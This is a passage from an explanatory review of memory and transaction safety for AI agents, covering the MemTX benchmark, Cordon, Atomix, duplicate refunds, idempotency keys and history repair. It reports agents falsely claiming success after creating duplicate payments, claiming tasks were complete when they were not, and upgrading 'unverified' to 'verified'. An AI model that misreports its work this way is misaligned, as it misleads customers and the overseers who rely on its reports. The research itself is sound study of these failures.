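The agents have five tools for memory and eleven for other work. Six of the eleven count as irreversible, including refunds and outgoing email, but all are mock tools that return fixed answers. The prompts, tools and order of events are the same for every design, and only the memory system changes.

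A program, not a language model, grades each case against an answer key. To pass, a design must end with the right committed beliefs, run every required action and no forbidden one, carry out every required withdrawal, and respect the permission rules. A forbidden call that the gate blocks doesn't count as a failure.

Li and colleagues used three open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.7-Flash) and two closed ones (GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5).

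### Why the controls matter

A memory system that blocked every write and every irreversible call could look perfectly safe if the test had no controls. Because 30 of the 90 cases are controls, such a system can pass at most 60 (67%), and probably fewer, since a trap can also require a correct record or a legitimate action.

Some controls test for subtler kinds of overblocking. In four of the harder controls, an agent legitimately derives a record, and someone then withdraws an unrelated record. A design fails if its repair also removes the legitimate record.

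A test by Xiong and colleagues shows that a single score can be misleading. An agent returned to its team with an earlier answer to a question, which was still right in some cases and outdated in others. Emptying the agent's memory removed every outdated answer but also every valid one. The agent's final answers were still right 96% to 98% of the time, because it could usually work them out again. Emptying the memory would therefore have looked like an excellent policy if judged only on accuracy, or only on the rejection of outdated answers.

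In the main MemTX suite, all nine designs allowed between 91% and 98% of legitimate actions on every model, so none of them was safe merely because it blocked most actions.

### The scores

Five of the eight designs compared with MemTX are Li and colleagues' own versions of published systems: TOKI, MemState, Khan's concurrency checks, Cordon (which runs an agent's tool calls as transactions) and Collaborative Memory (which controls who can read shared records). They made each of the other three by adding one MemTX feature to one of these systems: revocation of everything built on a withdrawn record, an action gate, or a permission check on derived records.

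The table gives the share of cases passed with the smallest model and with the strongest. Harm in the refund episodes was the same with both.

| Design | Main suite, Qwen3-8B | Main suite, GPT-5.5 | Harder suite, Qwen3-8B | Harder suite, GPT-5.5 | Downstream harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemTX | 95.6% | 75.6% | 87.5% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Cordon + revocation | 82.2% | 77.8% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 25% |
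| Collaborative Memory + permissions | 73.3% | 54.4% | 39.3% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Khan's system + gate | 67.8% | 61.1% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 25% |
| Cordon | 66.7% | 62.2% | 42.9% | 53.6% | 50% |
| Khan's system | 65.6% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 51.8% | 50% |
| Collaborative Memory | 62.2% | 55.6% | 39.3% | 46.4% | 50% |
| TOKI | 50.0% | 57.8% | 23.2% | 30.4% | 50% |
| MemState | 33.3% | 41.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 50% |

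MemTX caused no harm on any of the five models, and every other design caused harm on all five. On four models, each of the other designs caused harm in exactly 25% or 50% of episodes. On Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest model on most of these tests, their rates ranged from 12.5% to 33.3%, perhaps because that model often failed to complete the steps that lead to a refund.

MemTX also completed all 24 refund episodes correctly on GPT-5.5, while Cordon with revocation completed 12 and caused harm in six. But the sample is small, and zero harm in 24 episodes is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 12%. The repeated scores of exactly 25% and 50% also suggest that the episodes fall into a few groups that a design passes or fails as a whole. If so, these episodes provide less evidence than 24 independent ones would.

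On the main suite, MemTX came first on every model except GPT-5.5, where it passed 68 cases and Cordon with revocation passed 70. The two-case gap is no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, so this is a tie. On the harder suite with GPT-5.5, MemTX passed 52 cases and Cordon with revocation passed 43, and there was no case that only Cordon passed.

MemTX passed 86 of the main cases with Qwen3-8B but, oddly, only 68 with the much stronger GPT-5.5. Permissions probably explain more than half of the drop. With GPT-5.5, which sometimes leaves out the source of copied information, MemTX failed ten of the 90 cases on permissions, the same as the number of permission traps in the suite. Losing those ten would remove most of MemTX's 12-case lead over Cordon with revocation on Qwen3-8B, which would also help to explain the tie.

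### How TOKI rejected wrong values and still allowed harm

Li and colleagues also measured "abort recall", the share of wrong values that a design rejected or replaced. TOKI reached 96.7% on GPT-5.5, above MemTX's 92.2%, but half of TOKI's refund episodes ended in harm.

Both results can be true because TOKI only decides which of two contradictory values to keep. If the returns desk's "not eligible" arrives a minute after an agent has paid, TOKI can resolve the conflict correctly, but too late to stop the payment. It also doesn't repair the customer's profile, so an agent relying on that profile can still pay. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the lack of staging, gating and repair.

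A company that measured only how well its memory rejects wrong values could therefore badly overrate the safety of its refund agent.

The designs with one added feature suggest which features prevent harm. Adding an action gate to Khan's system halved harm on GPT-5.5, from 50% to 25%, although the system passed only one more case on the main suite. Adding revocation to Cordon also halved harm, and Cordon passed 14 more cases. Adding the permission check to Collaborative Memory left harm at 50%, which makes sense if the refund episodes involve wrong values rather than leaks. MemTX, which has both the gate and revocation, caused no harm, so the two may prevent harm in different episodes.

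### Removing parts of MemTX

Li and colleagues also removed parts of MemTX one at a time and reran the suites on two models. On the main suite, three parts each accounted for about 11 percentage points, or ten cases:

- Without conflict resolution, abort recall fell by at least 20 points.
- Without permission inheritance, agents could commit private information to shared records.
- Without cascading repair, MemTX carried out 92.6% of the required withdrawals.

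The losses are similar partly because Li and colleagues included ten traps for each kind of corruption, so removing a part that handles only one kind loses about ten cases. If the suite had twenty permission traps and five conflict traps, permission inheritance would look four times as important as the part that handles conflicts. The ablations show that each part does its job, but they don't show which part a company needs most.

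Removing MemTX's action gate, draft hiding or snapshots made no difference on the main suite. On the harder suite, each removal affected the group of traps designed to test that part. Without the gate, for instance, MemTX failed every trap in which an agent acts after a stale write. Each of these groups has only four traps, too few for a statistical test.

Some parts of MemTX made no measurable difference on either suite. One was the check at commit for pending withdrawals among a record's sources. The conflict check already catches the simple version of this problem, and the suites contain no case that needs the commit check. Another was repair by type. MemTX passed as many cases when it revoked every dependent record the same way instead of quarantining some and marking actions for compensation. Without repair by type, the company would lose the list of reservations to release and emails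 to correct, but the grading doesn't check for it.

### Objections to the tests

Li and colleagues designed both MemTX and the test suite, and the suite's six kinds of corruption are the six that MemTX targets. A rival without a permission check, for example, is bound to fail about ten cases. The controls partly offset this advantage, since they penalise a system that handles traps by blocking too much. The suite also includes two groups of harder traps, and Li and colleagues report that MemTX fails these on most or all models because of undeclared sources and repeated late writes. Neither the controls nor these results show that the traps resemble what goes wrong in ordinary use.

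There is some evidence that planted faults may not resemble the failures that occur without them. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people examine 360 runs of agent systems with no planted faults. They found that agents had broken a duty of their task in 43 runs. In 29 of these, an agent relied on something it had no evidence for, such as promising a shipment after a stock lookup had failed. In eight, an agent overstated its evidence, for instance by changing "unverified" to "verified". Conflicting writes and outdated records were not the main problem in any of the 43. However, many of the runs were benchmark tasks, which may give facts little time to go stale. An agent that keeps customer records for months could fail in other ways.

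The comparison is also limited because Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of the rival systems. They used the official MemState code as a check, but that helps for only one of the five. Collaborative Memory is designed to control access rather than accuracy, and MemState is only a prototype. The versions with added features make the comparison fairer, but each adds only one. The results are good evidence that several protections together work better than one, but weaker evidence that MemTX is the best way to combine them.

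The comparison also omits a simple baseline, an ordinary memory store with a rule that the agent must repeat the relevant lookup before any irreversible call. This rule might catch many outdated values with little overhead, though it wouldn't help when the lookup tool is wrong. Without this baseline, the tests can't show how much MemTX would add to such a rule.

The main runs with language models also left out the strong form of the action gate. Separate runs with the strong form and a matured store gave almost the same scores and again no harm, so the main results don't depend on which form is used.

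Finally, the mock tools always return the same result for the same query. Real order systems time out, their records change between lookups, and they sometimes process a request twice. MemTX took about as long as the other designs and used at most 14% more tokens, but this might change in a store with thousands of records and many agents.

### What other teams found

As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a rerun of the MemTX suites. Two teams have tested MemTX on other tasks, each comparing it with a method of their own.

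Yu and colleagues tested agents on 720 tasks with planted faults from four benchmarks, which cover everyday apps, command-line programming, teamwork between agents and a simulated market. They study problems such as a purchasing agent placing an order after it is told that its approval has been withdrawn. On average, agents scored 33.5 out of 100 when they simply tried again, 51.1 when a gate applied fixed rules, 57.2 with MemTX and 66.0 with the researchers' own system, CAVERT.

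MemTX's lead of about six points over fixed rules is encouraging because a rival team measured it on tasks that Li and colleagues didn't design. CAVERT may do better because it identifies the outdated fact and directs the agent to look it up again. In a related experiment, adding the same gate raised scores by 17.7 points with CAVERT's diagnoses and by 8.6 with fixed rules.

On 480 tasks without planted faults, agents scored 88.5% with no intervention, 86.7% with MemTX and a matured store, and 84.6% with MemTX and a store that had not matured. In a separate set of tasks, MemTX blocked 29 of 750 permitted actions. At that rate, a refund agent could delay about one legitimate payment in 26.

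Xiong and colleagues wrote their own version of MemTX and tested it on changes that no message states outright, such as the broken leg that rules out cycling to work. MemTX didn't help much. It scored 30.0% with a Qwen model, against 28.3% for a plain memory store, but 62.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 70.3%. This is not surprising, because MemTX looks for conflicting claims about the same fact, and a message about a broken leg makes no claim about commuting. When updates did state the new facts, MemTX scored one to three points above the plain store. Both tests measured answers to questions and involved no irreversible actions, so they don't contradict the refund results. They suggest that MemTX adds little when the hard part is noticing that something has changed.

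### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Li and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can't replace disciplined handling of memory. Their strongest evidence is that every rival design caused exactly as much harm with GPT-5.5 as with Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. For example, TOKI's abort recall rose from 88.9% with Qwen3-8B to 96.7% with GPT-5.5, but its harm stayed at 50%.

Intelligence alone would probably not help in some of these cases, because a wrong record that looks normal gives even a good model no sign of the error. A better model might look up the order again before paying, but the refund episodes replay beliefs that the agents had already committed, so it probably had little chance to. The episodes may therefore underestimate what a cautious model could do.

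A stronger model can also make a protection less effective, as the permission results for GPT-5.5 show.

Other results favour using a better model. In Xiong and colleagues' test of unstated changes, the plain memory store scored 42 points higher with Gemini 3 Flash than with the Qwen model, a far bigger difference than MemTX made with either model. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes replaying two models' proposed updates to a memory store under several rules for accepting them. For DeepSeek, the strictest dependency check reduced the average error in the store from 0.140 to 0.121. For GLM, the error was only 0.013 when the store accepted every update, and stricter rules either left it unchanged or raised it to as much as 0.026. When a model rarely makes mistakes, such rules have few errors to catch, and each correct update they reject leaves an old value in the store.

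Better models seem to make fewer wrong updates and notice more changes, so fewer errors reach the store. But they don't stop another agent's late write from replacing a correction, and they can't reverse a refund that went out before the correction arrived.

What an agent does after a block also depends on the information it gets from the gate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports a test in which another writer's change had made an action unsafe and a gate had blocked it. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and could read only a copy of the data, retried the action after 48.2% of blocks. With access to the authoritative current data, they retried after 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when agents also learned that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they learned which condition it was and the current value. The gate stayed in place throughout, so the better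 messages reduced how often it had to block an unsafe retry.

Nobody appears to have repeated the refund episodes with models newer than the five that Li and colleagues tested. Even GPT-5.6-sol, the later model in the main StateWise experiment, often acted unsafely on a single corrupted record. A more informative test would give a current model an ordinary memory store and a working lookup tool, and count how often it checks order 841 before it pays the refund.

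## Delaying, undoing and compensating actions

An agent with a good memory store and a careful gate can still pay a refund based on an outdated fact, because the fact can change between the check and the payment. A system can shorten that interval, delay the payment, or try to reverse it afterwards. None of these catches every wrong payment, and a failed attempt can leave a false record of what happened in the agent's memory.

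### Between the check and the payment

Security researchers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use. The user of Khan's flight-booking agent changed the trip date during this gap, while the agent was still drafting its request. An attacker who can change the data could also exploit the gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, August 2025) is an early study of this problem. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. They kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and weren't about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. They judged by hand that in 56 of these, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime.

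Together, three defences reduced the share of GPT-4o's executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky plans, but this reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third fused two tools into one, so that software ran them back to back without waiting for the model. In the Slack environment, this cut the gap between the two tool calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

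The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It may count only what the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, which is also 12% of 66. If so, it leaves out most of the vulnerable runs. The study also measured opportunities for harm rather than actual harm.

Persistent memory makes the gap between check and action much longer. If an agent makes a payment based on a record from last week, the check is a week old, and fusing two tools shortens that gap by only two seconds. Fusing helps only if one of the fused tools repeats the lookup.

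### Checking inside the write

Few researchers have studied this gap under its security name. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists two papers, *Mind the Gap* and one on agents that operate a web browser, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this browser problem within a single step, between the agent choosing a button and pressing it. Work on databases for agents, such as Khan's check before a write, addresses much the same gap in other terms.

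*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* reports the most informative later test. The test implemented sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, in PostgreSQL and had another writer change the data at the worst possible moment. Reading and checking the data before writing produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check.

The separate check did much better when the changes came at random times. It allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66% without a check in one busy setting. A fresh lookup just before a payment should therefore prevent most accidental errors, because few changes occur in the last few milliseconds. It offers less protection against an attacker who can time the change.

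A database can eliminate the gap between check and write by doing both in one operation, such as "mark order 841 as refunded if it is still eligible and nobody has refunded it yet". In the tests, this produced no unsafe writes on the conditions the researchers had declared, and it never blocked an action because of a harmless change. A guard that only checked whether the record's version number had changed was equally safe, but it blocked the action in 80% of harmless cases. When that guard relied on the version number in the model's own request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen.

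The combined check catches only hazards covered by its written conditions. When the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires at the last moment, the check missed all five every time. A database also can't lock data it doesn't hold. When a separate service handled authorisation, a badly timed withdrawal of permission led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of trials. A refund has the same weakness, because the shop's database records that the order is eligible but a payment provider moves the money.

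### How Cordon stages a refund

If the system can't check and pay in one step, it can at least prepare everything first and release the outside effects together at the end. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 runtime that does this for a whole task. The runtime sits between the agent and its tools and treats the task as one transaction with three phases: prepare, validate, and commit or abort.

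Suppose an agent is about to mark order 841 as refunded in a local file, pay the customer £60 and email a confirmation. In the prepare phase, Cordon writes the file change to a private copy that only the agent can read. It puts the payment and the email into an "outbox" without sending them. Each outbox entry includes the recipient, the content, the earlier results it was built from, any approval it needs, and an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request.

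Next, Cordon checks the task as a whole. It may commit a transaction *T* only if

valid(*T*, *C*) and staged(*E*) and recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *C* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. *E* is the set of outside effects, which must all still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. If the transaction passes, Cordon commits the file change and releases the payment and the email. If it fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels both outbox entries, so the customer is never told about the refund.

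Checking the whole task catches problems that checking each call separately would miss. In the main example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each step is routine, but together they could send the secret to the wrong people.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows that they built themselves, involving leaked secrets, writes to sensitive files, mass deletions and similar problems. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. Tasks took 23% longer on average when every requested approval was granted. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

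In a separate test of failed tasks, Cordon undid the local changes in about four milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. When the files were instead reset with Git and leftover files deleted, the agent could resume correctly in 12. These trials involved only local files, which Cordon controls. Cordon can't undo a payment it has already released, and can only keep a record for audit or compensation.

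### How Atomix lets effects settle

Mohammadi and colleagues published Atomix a few months earlier, in February 2026. Cordon checks whether a task breaks a rule, while Atomix mainly checks whether earlier work could still change what the task depends on. Atomix separates running a tool from making its effect final. It runs reversible actions at once and undoes them if the transaction fails, but it holds back irreversible ones and tells the agent that the call is queued.

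A company that uses Atomix has to label refunds as reversible or irreversible. If the provider allows cancellation while a refund is pending, the company could label it reversible. Atomix would then request the refund immediately and cancel it if something went wrong. If the company labels it irreversible, Atomix delays the refund along with the confirmation email. The irreversible label is safer for order 841, because a pending refund can settle before anyone cancels it.

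When the agent has finished, Atomix "seals" the transaction, meaning that nobody can add further reads or effects. Each transaction has a number for its place in the order of work. Each resource, such as order 841, has a marker called a frontier, which shows how far the work on it has progressed. Atomix lets a transaction *T* settle only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or may affect

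where *e*(*T*) is the transaction's number. The orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, moves the frontier up to that number only when all earlier work on the resource is over.

Suppose the refund is transaction 7 and a supervisor's unfinished review of order 841 is transaction 5. Atomix holds the refund and the email until the review finishes. If the supervisor changes the order to "not eligible", the refund agent's earlier reading is out of date, so Atomix aborts transaction 7 and drops both. If the supervisor leaves the order unchanged, Atomix releases both.

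Atomix can't release the payment and the email at the same instant because the payment provider and the mail server are separate systems, so one might succeed and the other fail. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went through. It is sensible to send the payment first, since a late email does less damage than an email about money that never arrives.

The main test of Atomix's holding mechanism used real email and web connections. In 500 trials the transaction failed, for example because of a tool error or an outdated reading, so the email should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it sent all 500 legitimate ones in a matching set. A system that relied on compensation sent 80% of the bad emails, and one that restored a checkpoint and tried again sent 40%. Two other designs also sent none, but they needed more custom code for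 each tool. When the researchers gave the email the wrong label, Atomix sent 60% of the bad ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 30 simulated shop tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Without leaving leftovers or duplicates, agents finished 17 tasks with Atomix, 16 by restoring checkpoints, and at most two with any other method. The advantage of Atomix over checkpoints therefore comes from holding back irreversible effects, not from general recovery from faults.

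### A wrong belief that passes every check

Suppose the customer's profile wrongly contains the line "refund due on 841". The agent reads it, stages the £60 payment and a confirmation email, and finishes its task. Cordon accepts the transaction as valid because the customer asked for a refund, the agent may issue refunds, and company policy allows them. Atomix lets the transaction settle because nobody else is working on the order. Both systems then make the payment and send the email.

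Neither condition for committing requires the order to actually be eligible. Chen and colleagues write that Cordon doesn't try to provide complete semantic correctness, and Mohammadi and colleagues leave semantic checks to the company. In the MemTX tests, a version of Cordon still allowed harm in half of the refund episodes.

The delay helps only if someone discovers the error in time and the correction reaches the waiting transaction. If the supervisor corrects the order but the agent has read only the customer's profile, Atomix detects no change in anything the agent used. The transaction would have to list both the order and the profile as sources, and the software that connects Atomix to the memory store would have to treat the two as related.

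Atomix lets a company add its own check just before a transaction settles. A fresh lookup of order 841 at that point would catch an outdated profile, but not a mistake in the order system itself.

### What compensation can't do

If the wrong refund has gone out, the shop can try to offset it. Database researchers proposed this idea in 1987 for long jobs split into steps, where each step has a second action that compensates for it if a later step fails. This works better for bookings that can be cancelled than for a settled refund, which the shop can't take back on its own.

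*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats compensation as an external action that can itself fail. For example, an agent might try to cancel a pending £60 refund and get no reply, so it doesn't know whether the cancellation worked. If it assumes the cancellation failed and charges the customer's card to recover the money, the customer loses £60 if the cancellation had in fact worked.

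Undoing one action can disrupt another that depends on it. If a shop has reserved £60 for a refund and a payment from that reserve is still pending, releasing the reserve could leave the payment without funds. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't allow an agent to undo a step while a later effect that depends on it exists or is pending.

Successful compensation may still leave work to do. An agent that recovers a payment from the wrong customer still has to pay the right one. Compensation also doesn't erase the original mistake. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

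### When the reply never arrives

A lost reply can cause trouble even when the agent's belief is correct. Suppose order 841 is eligible for a refund. The agent requests the refund, but the connection times out. The provider may never have received the request, may have paid the refund but its reply was lost, or may still be processing the request.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it. The check works if the effect is visible by then, but fails if the first request is still on its way.

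Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a payment is made exactly once after a timeout. When a payment request times out at 10:00, the provider may never have received it, or it may be stuck in a queue and go through at 10:30. An agent that looks at 10:01 finds no payment in either case. If it would ever retry in the first case, say at 10:05, it must do the same in the second, because everything it has seen is identical. The customer then gets paid twice. An agent that never retries avoids this but leaves some customers unpaid.

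To measure how often this happens, Li built LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and support tickets. The services fail in twelve ways, and a hidden ledger records every effect. The experiments cover 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, they created one in 74% of runs. The agent sees no error in that case, so it has no reason to check. Across all models, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate.

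Letting agents look up past actions can increase duplicates. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models usually asked a human operator and created duplicates in 13% of runs with these kinds of failure. When they could look up past actions, they trusted the results and created duplicates in 28% to 31% of such runs.

In LIMBO, refunding a charge a second time has no effect, because the billing service detects that the money has already been returned. For order 841, a duplicate confirmation email would be the bigger risk, because the mail service sends a new message for every request and its "sent" folder lags by two minutes. But a shop that issues refunds as new payments or store credit doesn't have this protection against duplicate refunds.

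### Keys, waiting and safe retries

An idempotency key solves the problem if the service supports it. The agent attaches a unique label to its first request and reuses that label for every retry. The service carries out at most one request per label, so a delayed original and its retry produce only one payment. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write that needed a key accepted one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

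Alternatively, if every request takes effect within two minutes or not at all, the agent can wait two minutes, plus any delay in the display, and then check once whether the request took effect. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% correct results. The next table shows the results for delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Every action done exactly once | Average time per task |
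|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys attached by software | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

An agent can't add key support to somebody else's service. Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) ask how it should use what the service does offer. Under their rule, the agent may retry only if this causes no new violation in any situation that fits the evidence, however unlikely. SafeCommit used a similar rule for deciding whether to act in the first place.

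If the provider stores idempotency keys for 24 hours, the agent can safely repeat the refund request with the same key after an hour, but not after two days, when the provider would treat it as new. Without a key, the agent can safely retry only if a current lookup shows no refund and no earlier request can still go through. If it can't confirm both, it should wait, work on other parts of the task, or hand the case to a person.

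The researchers tested the rule on 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28, and so did each of three simpler methods with the same safety rule. Compared with one of the simpler methods, the planner saved about 2% in simulated fees but needed roughly 70 times as much computing time to choose its actions. In most of the other nine cases, all four methods ended by handing the task to a person. A short list of rules about keys, lookups and delays might therefore be enough for a refund agent.

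Language models seemed to need more help. In 58 paired trials, two small open models proposed actions while a separate check blocked anything unsafe. They safely completed nine trials when given only the evidence and a list of possible actions, and 30 when the planner also recommended the next step. Their false claims that the task was complete fell from 218 to 76 with the recommendation.

Real services would be harder to handle because the simulated controller had a full list of possible outcomes, including how future attempts might turn out, and a payment provider doesn't supply one. The cases also came from task types the researchers had used in development, and the researchers didn't test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped the models as much as the planner's advice did.

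### How rare rollback is

Cordon and Atomix are unusual because they can undo actions at all. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found only 27 with some form of rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded after a memory had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

Even this low count probably overstates how common rollback is in the field, because most of the survey's search rounds deliberately looked for neglected topics such as rollback, deletion and permissions. The share of surveyed works with rollback rose from zero in 2023 to just under 10% in 2026. Ding and colleagues describe their counts as estimates, because the sample is incomplete and assigning works to categories takes judgement.

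### Repairing the record after the payment

If the refund on order 841 turns out to be a mistake, the agent's memory is the easiest thing to fix. Somebody could delete the wrong record, restore an old copy of the memory store, or rewrite the history so that the agent appears to have made the right decision, but the customer would still have the money. In November 2026, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested what happens when a cleaned history no longer matches the world (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*).

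Their first experiment used a puzzle-like benchmark in which an agent fills in a plan, such as meals and venues for a week. They took 319 cases where an agent had just saved a wrong entry, edited the agent's history but not the plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that the new agent got right.

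Recovery was 66% with a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% with a note of the same length that had no useful content. When the history was instead rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value to begin with, recovery was 44%, below the 50% that agents reached with the original history, which included the mistake. Both edits showed the new agent the correct value, so seeing it was not enough to improve recovery. The false history may have led agents to treat the entry as finished, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because much of the loss came from entries that the edit never mentioned.

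The two edits differed in more than truthfulness. The note came as a message from the user, while the false version appeared as the agent's own action. Models may pay more attention to errors that a user points out. Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test a false note or a truthful correction inside the history, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to honesty alone.

The second experiment used AppWorld and varied the state of the database as well as the history. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept or removed the change, and the history showed a receipt reporting either success or failure. The table shows how often the same two models then completed the whole task.

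| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |

Agents did better with a true receipt in both rows, even when it reported a failure. The researchers repeated the test with six more models. In six of the eight models overall, the benefit of a success receipt clearly depended on whether the change was really there. By a slightly looser statistical standard, this was true of seven. A false failure receipt could also lead to duplicates. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The wording may explain part of this difference, since the failure receipt also included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

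These experiments edited histories mid-task, not memory stores that last for months, but repairing memory could easily cause similar mistakes. If the shop restores a copy of its memory from before the refund, the record of the payment disappears, and the next agent may pay again. If somebody rewrites the history to show that the agent refused the refund, nobody will try to recover the money. StateWise and MemTX avoid part of this problem by keeping old values or logging the actions that a bad belief has caused.

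A repair to the agent's memory should therefore correct the mistaken belief but keep the record of the action. For order 841, the memory might contain one record that the order was not eligible, another that the shop paid £60 anyway, and a third that the money is still outstanding. The agent should change the third record only after checking with the payment provider.
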